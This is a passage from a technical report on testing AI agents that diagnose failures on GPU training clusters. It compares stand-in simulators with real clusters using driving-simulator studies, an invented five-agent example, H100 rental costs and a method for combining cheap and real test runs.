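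Some tests only measure the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, without moving the car. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared this distance with scores from interactive simulation for 83 planners and found almost no correlation. *NAVSIM* (2024) cites a program that matched the best systems on this kind of test, on a popular dataset, using only its own car's motion and no view of the road. About 75% of the scenes in that dataset involved simple straight driving.

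Replaying the other cars' recorded movements affects some planners' scores more than others. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers, scored 90 with replayed traffic and 83 when the other cars could react. CaRL's own planner, which learned by trial and error in simulation, scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. The two planners' scores were therefore close with replayed traffic but further apart when the other cars could react.

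Reactive cars can be unrealistic too. Those in nuPlan follow simple rules and mainly adjust their speed to the car ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with cars controlled by a model trained on human driving, which can also change lanes and give way. The table shows how four of the paper's eight planners scored on a set of difficult scenes.

| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
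|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with some learning) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

The two leading planners lost their places to the two learned ones, yet the rank correlation across all eight planners is 0.71, which might seem reassuring on its own. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners benefit from simple traffic. However, one learned planner, RasterModel, lost about a point.

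Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) also warn in *When Planners Meet Reality* that passive, rule-based traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias rankings. They found that scores fell by different amounts when the traffic became more realistic, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). The 2026 paper adds that some scoring rules reward staying close to the recorded human path, so a planner can lose points for driving well in a different way.

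### NAVSIM and its successor

NAVSIM is a compromise between recorded and interactive driving tests. A planner receives real camera images once and plans a four-second path that it can't revise. Software then simulates the car following that path while the other cars move as recorded, and scores the planner on collisions, staying on the road and progress. The other cars don't react to the planner's car, but four seconds leaves little time for that to matter. In tests with 151 planners, these scores correlated more strongly with nuPlan's interactive scores than distance from the human driver's path did. But because a planner plans only once, it never has to recover from its own small errors.

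Cao and colleagues added a second stage, which became NAVSIM v2. Before the test, software generates camera images from many positions around the point where the human driver ended up. The planner chooses a new path from each one. Its score at position $x_i$ then receives a weight of

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the point that the planner's first path reached and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Positions near that point therefore count most. The Pearson correlation with nuPlan's interactive score was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, and the test needed only a sixth as many interactions.

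This resembles recording the results of likely probes in advance, but the weighting would not work for most probes on a cluster, because the result of replacing machine 12 does not help predict what would happen if the agent replaced machine 13. A road, by contrast, looks much the same from half a metre to the left.

Recorded tests can also favour cautious agents. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, an interactive simulator. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90, but SafeDrive dropped from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. It was best at avoiding collisions but made slower progress than the leaders, and Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Slow agents may have the same advantage on recorded telemetry.

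These driving studies compare replay with a more interactive simulator, not with real driving. They are good evidence that replay can change scores and rankings, but they don't show which simulator best predicts performance on real roads.

### A paired test on a cluster

A cluster tester could follow the same method as Kadian and colleagues.

1. Choose agents that differ in ability and use different underlying models. Fix their versions, tools and time limits.
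2. Inject a set of faults into jobs on the real cluster, and reproduce the same jobs and faults on the stand-in.
3. Run every agent on every case in both places, starting from a clean state each time, and score the answers by the same rules.
4. Compare the scores overall and for each fault class.
5. If the results lead to changes in the stand-in, test the changed version on agents that played no part in choosing them.

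The invented scores below show what the results could look like. Five agents each attempt 50 failures on the stand-in and the same 50 on a real cluster.

| Invented agent | Solved on stand-in | Solved on real cluster | Stand-in rank | Real rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 (82%) | 26 (52%) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 37 (74%) | 30 (60%) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 33 (66%) | 24 (48%) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
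| D | 29 (58%) | 15 (30%) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 20 (40%) | 17 (34%) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\times(25-1)} = 0.8$$

The Pearson correlation is 0.79. The stand-in reverses the order of A and B, whose real scores differ by 8 percentage points, and of D and E, whose real scores differ by 4. The MMRV is therefore (8 + 8 + 0 + 4 + 4)/5, or 4.8 points. Anyone who used the stand-in to choose the best agent would pick A, whose real score is 8 points below B's. The stand-in also overestimates success by 19 points on average, with overestimates ranging from 6 points for E to 30 for A.

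A correlation of 0.8 across only five agents is weak evidence that stand-in scores predict real-cluster scores. A stand-in that ranked the agents at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more one time in 15, because 8 of the 120 possible rankings do. For a Pearson correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.99, though it is only approximate for such a small sample.

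The real scores are uncertain too. If A had solved three fewer real cases, it would have fallen behind C, and the rank correlation would have been 0.6. If B had solved five fewer instead, the correlation would have been 0.9. Running more cases would make each score more precise, but the correlation would still be calculated from only five agents.

With 16 agents, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.93. Sixteen versions of one agent would provide less evidence than this interval suggests, because they would probably share strengths and weaknesses. NAVSIM evaluated many versions of a few planners, so it also checked the correlation within each of five planner types.

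Including a very weak agent can make the stand-in look more predictive than it is. If a sixth agent solved nothing on either the stand-in or the real cluster, the Pearson correlation would rise from 0.79 to about 0.95, although A would still score above B on the stand-in. A tester choosing between good agents should also report the correlation among the good ones alone.

### Step times and agent scores

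Makers of cluster simulators report small timing errors, but these measure how well a simulator predicts the length of a training step, not how well an agent's score on it predicts the agent's score on a real cluster. Kadian and colleagues make a similar distinction between a simulator's fidelity and its predictivity. In their tests, the simulator that ranked agents most accurately had no random error in its movements, although real robots never move exactly as instructed.

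Suppose a cluster simulator predicts every step time within 1% but gives all healthy ranks identical timings. Every agent would get full marks for finding a slow rank, so the scores would not show which agent is better. Another simulator might make every operation 30% too long but keep the differences between ranks in proportion. Agents that look for stragglers by comparing ranks could still score about the same as on a real cluster.

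Timing accuracy still matters when an agent's conclusion depends on it, such as when a simulator overstates the share of step time spent on communication. But measuring how much it affects the scores requires a paired test.

As of December 2026, a search of research preprints found no study that had run the same agents on both a stand-in and a real training cluster, though companies may have unpublished results. The closest work it found is at Tencent, where Zhou and colleagues are trying out agents that start from the alerts of a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs and combine them with the job's parallel layout and fault history. They report no scores for the same agents on a stand-in.

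## What a test costs on rented clusters and on stand-ins

A paired test needs at least some episodes on a real cluster, and a tester has to know what each one costs before choosing how many to run. The cost of a whole evaluation is roughly

$$C = F L + A F R\,(G h p + m)$$

Here $A$ agents each attempt $F$ fault cases $R$ times. Each episode uses $G$ GPUs for $h$ hours at $p$ per GPU-hour and costs another $m$ in model usage. Each fault case costs $L$ in engineering labour.

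Suppose four agents each attempt 50 faults three times, for a total of 600 three-hour episodes. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, an episode on 1,024 GPUs costs $9,216 and all 600 cost about $5.5 million. On 16 GPUs, an episode costs $144 and all 600 cost $86,400. Neither total includes labour or model usage.

### Where three hours go

The agent's investigation takes up only part of an episode. Wang and colleagues, explaining why Cloud-OpsBench replays recordings, note that every live run also has to reach a clean state, warm up its workload, activate and check the fault, and restore the system afterwards. A tester pays for these steps again for every agent and every repeat. The table shows one plausible way to divide the three hours.

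| Part of the episode | Minutes | Cost on 1,024 GPUs | Cost on 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the job and warm it up | 20 | $1,024 | $16 |
| Inject the fault and check it | 15 | $768 | $12 |
| Run the agent's queries and probes | 45 | $2,304 | $36 |
| Wait while the agent thinks | 45 | $2,304 | $36 |
| Test a fix past the step that failed | 30 | $1,536 | $24 |
| Restore a clean state | 25 | $1,280 | $20 |

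Start-up takes longer on larger clusters. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues found that opening NCCL's connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step could take several minutes, while a normal one took about 20 seconds. They did not repeat the measurements to average out noise, because experiments at that scale used too many resources.

A tester can save start-up time by injecting several faults into one job, as Meta did to check its diagnostic tool. That tool only observes the job, but an agent may change settings or code, and anything it leaves behind could affect the next episode.

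An agent's thinking time is expensive on a rented cluster because the GPUs must hold the hung job's state while the agent decides what to do next. At $3 per GPU-hour, 1,024 GPUs cost about $51 a minute. Cutting ten minutes of thinking saves $512 at that scale, compared with $8 on 16 GPUs, so on a large cluster a fast model with a high price per token can be cheaper to test than a slow model with a low one.

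Model usage is usually a small part of the cost. At an assumed $10 per episode, 600 episodes cost $6,000, which is 0.1% of the GPU bill on the large cluster and 7% on the small one. In snapshot replay, however, it is the main running cost. Wang and colleagues ran one model in several agent designs and found similar accuracy at very different token costs, and spending more did not consistently produce better diagnoses.

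### What a cluster rents for in late 2026

The prices below are for NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022 that many training clusters still use. They come from Together AI's *NVIDIA H100*, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* and sources on Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.19 per H100-hour in US regions before an update due in October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), last updated that month, reports that the rate then rose to $5.97.

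| Offer | GPUs | Shortest term | Price per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, on demand | 8 to 4,000 | Pay as you go | $3.99 |
| Together AI, reserved | 8 to 4,000 | 7 days | $3.69 |
| Together AI, reserved for longer | 8 to 4,000 | 31 days | $3.45 |
| Nebius, on demand | Large clusters on request | Pay as you go | $4.50 |
| Lambda, small cluster | 16 | 2 weeks | $6.16 |
| Lambda, larger cluster | 256 | 2 weeks | $5.54 |
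| AWS Capacity Block | Up to 512 per block | 1 day | $5.97 |

Many of the cheaper H100 prices are for single machines, but testing collectives that cross the network requires a cluster. Lambda charges $3.99 per GPU-hour for one machine with eight GPUs and $6.16 per GPU-hour for a 16-GPU cluster.

Minimum rental terms can make testers pay for more time than they need. A tester who wanted Lambda's 256 GPUs for one afternoon would have to pay for two weeks, or about $477,000. AWS blocks run from one day to several weeks, and customers pay up front, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* adds that customers can't cancel a block and that AWS begins shutting down the machines half an hour before the block ends. One day on 1,024 GPUs costs about $147,000 and fits seven three-hour episodes, at about $21,000 each.

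An AWS block holds at most 64 machines, or 512 GPUs, so a test on 1,024 GPUs needs two blocks. AWS places machines in the same block close together but doesn't promise this across blocks, and slower links between the two blocks could look like a fault. A customer can hold up to 256 machines, or 2,048 GPUs, at once. Tencent's misleading network alarm involved about 10,000 GPUs, and to test agents at that scale, a tester would probably have to negotiate a contract or own the cluster.

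Owners who run tests on their own clusters give up training time instead of paying rent. Xi and colleagues say that production jobs occupy most GPUs at AI developers, leaving only hundreds or even tens for development and debugging.

Prices also changed quickly over the past year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. An earlier price list, Together AI's *GPU Clusters*, offered H100s at $2.20 for a week or more, but the company now charges $3.69 for 7 to 30 days. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* put the median advertised price at $3.53. The illustrative $3 is between that advertised price and the $2.74 customers paid, but it is below every cluster price in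 the table.

Preemptible GPUs cost less because the provider can take them back. Together AI charges $2.00 per H100-hour for them, and Nebius charges from $0.79. They are a poor choice for a live diagnosis test because losing a machine during an episode would add a real failure to the injected one.

### The same test at current prices

The next table shows what the 600-episode test costs at these prices. It also includes snapshot replay, in which the tester rents the large cluster only once for each of the 50 faults.

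| Price per GPU-hour | 600 live episodes, 1,024 GPUs | 50 recordings, 1,024 GPUs | 600 live episodes, 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00, illustrative | $5.53 million | $461,000 | $86,400 |
| $3.99, Together AI on demand | $7.35 million | $613,000 | $114,900 |
| $5.97, AWS Capacity Blocks | $11.00 million | $917,000 | $171,900 |

Newer GPUs cost more. At Together AI's on-demand price of $9.29 for NVIDIA's B200, the 600 large episodes would cost about $17.1 million, although a faster GPU might finish some parts of an episode sooner.

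On one cluster, the live test's 600 three-hour episodes would take 75 days without a break. Reserving the cluster for those 75 days at $3.45 would cost $6.36 million. Booking 90 days would allow 36 minutes of delay per episode but raise the cost to $7.63 million.

The recording prices include three hours of cluster time per fault. Recording a fault doesn't require waiting for an agent, so one hour may be enough. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cut the cost from $461,000 to $154,000, though also recording the results of likely probes would reduce the saving.

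Replay's cost advantage grows with every new agent. Adding a fifth agent to the live test takes 150 more episodes and $1.38 million at $3 per GPU-hour, while adding one to the replay test costs only its model usage. However, three attempts at one recording measure only the variation in the agent's behaviour. To include variation in the fault, the tester would need to record each fault several times, and three recordings of each would also cost $1.38 million.

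### Labour, and whether to repeat a case

Someone has to design each fault, check that it produces the intended symptom, remove traces of the injector and write the answer key. At an assumed 40 hours per case and $150 an hour, this work costs $300,000 for 50 cases, which changes the comparison considerably.

| Design, at $3 per GPU-hour | GPUs | Labour | Model usage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
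| Live, 1,024 GPUs | $5,529,600 | $300,000 | $6,000 | $5,835,600 |
| Snapshot replay of 1,024 GPUs | $460,800 | $300,000 | $6,000 | $766,800 |
| Live, 16 GPUs | $86,400 | $300,000 | $6,000 | $392,400 |

The small cluster needs 64 times fewer GPU-hours than the large one, but the test is only about 15 times cheaper because labour makes up 76% of the small test's cost. The tester may spend more hours on each small case to make it behave like a fault on 1,024 GPUs, for example by emulating the larger job with PrismLLM.

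Whether a tester should repeat cases or write new ones also depends on how GPU costs compare with labour costs. Suppose differences between faults cause half of the variation in an agent's scores, and chance differences between attempts at the same fault cause the other half. Three attempts at each of 50 faults then measure the agent's average score as precisely as one attempt at each of 75 faults.

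On 1,024 GPUs, using 75 faults once each would halve the GPU bill, saving about $2.8 million. Writing the 25 extra cases would add only $150,000 in labour, so adding cases is the cheaper way to gain precision. On 16 GPUs, the same change would save $43,200 and still add $150,000 in labour, so repeating cases is cheaper. Some repeats are worth keeping in either test to measure how consistent an agent is.

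### Meta's 64-GPU trials

Few organisations have published the cost of letting agents repeatedly run real training jobs. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) gives the most detailed account, describing agents used at Meta to improve a model for ranking search suggestions. The agents designed trials rather than diagnosing failures, but each trial was a real training job on 64 GPUs.

The system completed 1,252 runs in 31 days. The median run took 3.54 hours from submission to results, and the middle 80% took between 2.75 and 5.12 hours. Li and colleagues put the total at about 360,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.08 million at $3 per GPU-hour, or about $860 per completed run, including the cost of failed attempts. The estimate is probably somewhat too high because the recorded times include queueing and other delays, when a job may not have held any GPUs.

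The 600 live episodes on 1,024 GPUs would need 1.8 million GPU-hours, five times as many as Meta's whole campaign. The 16-GPU version would need 28,800 GPU-hours, or 8% of Meta's total.

Another 2,798 attempts failed or had to start again, mostly because of temporary infrastructure errors. They averaged 13 minutes each and used about 600 of the roughly 5,600 job-hours, so they added little to the bill. Such errors could do more harm in a diagnosis test by mixing real faults with injected ones, so the budget should allow for discarding and repeating the affected episodes.

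Meta also used 155 of the completed runs, or 12%, to measure how much results varied by chance, so the system could ignore improvements too small to be meaningful. The healthy controls in a diagnosis test similarly add to its cost.

The system made roughly 1,200 calls to Claude Opus 4.8 for research, ideas and code, about one for every 300 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $900 of GPU time per call. An agent that confirms its diagnoses by rerunning training jobs would have a similar split between GPU and model costs, so fewer or smaller reruns would save far more than a cheaper model.

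Some of the monitoring that a diagnosis test needs also takes up GPU time. Meta's early runs took 6 to 10 hours, and reporting metrics less often was one of the changes that later made training faster. Xi and colleagues found that the PyTorch profiler lengthened training steps by up to 20% in a 128-GPU job.

### Combining many cheap runs with a few real ones

A tester can combine 500 cheap episodes on a stand-in with 20 on a real cluster. The real episodes show how the agent does on the cluster, and the cheap ones can correct the result if the 20 faults were unusually easy or hard.

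To do this, the tester runs an agent on $n$ faults on the real cluster and on the same faults in the stand-in. The agent also attempts other faults in the stand-in, for a total of $N$ stand-in runs. The adjusted average is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}_n - b\,(\bar{x}_n-\bar{x}_N)$$

where $\bar{y}_n$ is the average real score, $\bar{x}_n$ is the average stand-in score on the paired faults, and $\bar{x}_N$ is the average over all the stand-in runs. The multiplier $b$ is the change in real score that goes with a one-point change in stand-in score.

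For example, suppose an agent solves 9 of 20 faults (45%) on the real cluster. In the stand-in, it solves 14 of the same 20 (70%) and 62% of all 500 faults, so the 20 paired faults are easier than average by 8 percentage points. On the real cluster, it solves 9 of the 14 faults it solved in the stand-in and none of the other six, so $b$ is 9/14, or about 0.64. The adjusted score is 45% − 0.64 × 8%, or about 40%.

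The stand-in is much easier than the cluster in this example, but that doesn't bias the result. The adjustment uses only the difference between two stand-in averages, so a constant error cancels out.

The variance of the adjusted average, which measures its uncertainty, is approximately

$$s^2\left[\frac{1-r^2}{n}+\frac{r^2}{N}\right]$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the real scores. The correlation $r$ compares one agent's scores on the same faults in the two settings, whereas the correlations used to judge a stand-in's ranking compare different agents. The term with $n$ is the uncertainty that the stand-in cannot predict, so only real runs reduce it. The term with $N$ covers the predictable part, which cheap runs reduce.

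With real runs alone, the variance would be $s^2/n$, so the tester can also use the formula to calculate how many real runs would give the same variance as the combination. The table uses 20 real runs and 500 stand-in runs. At $9,216 for a real run and $144 for a stand-in run on 16 GPUs, the combination costs about $256,000 per agent, before labour and model usage.

| Correlation | Equivalent number of real runs | Cost of that many real runs |
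|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | $202,000 |
| 0.5 | 26 | $243,000 |
| 0.8 | 52 | $478,000 |
| 0.95 | 150 | $1,380,000 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the combination costs about half as much as getting the same precision from real runs alone. At 0.3, the tester would do better to spend the money on 27 real runs and no stand-in. The two options break even at about 0.54.

Even the better results are fairly imprecise. For an agent that solves about half the cases, 20 real runs give a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and the equivalent of 52 runs reduces it to about 14.

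Adding stand-in runs soon stops helping much. With 20 real runs and a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of stand-in runs would give only the precision of 56 real runs. The tester could get about that precision for the same $256,000 with 23 real runs and 308 stand-in runs.

The formula assumes that the 20 paired faults are a random sample of the 500. If the tester chooses the faults that are easiest to inject on a real cluster, the adjusted average may be wrong in a way the formula doesn't account for. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten attempts at each of 50 faults provide less information than 500 different faults, so the table would overstate their value.

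When scores are pass or fail, an easy stand-in also limits how strongly its results can correlate with those from the cluster. In the example, the agent solved every fault in the stand-in that it solved on the cluster, which is the best possible match between success rates of 70% in the stand-in and 45% on the cluster. The correlation is still only 0.59, so the combination is worth about 30 real runs. To reach 0.8 with the same real success rate, the agent could solve no more than about 56% of the paired faults in the stand-in. A tester could therefore save money on real runs by making the stand-in harder, provided the added difficulty comes from the same things that make the real cases hard.

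The correlation is uncertain after only 20 pairs. For a measured value of 0.59, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8. That range includes the break-even point, so the tester still couldn't be sure that the 500 cheap runs had been worth their cost.
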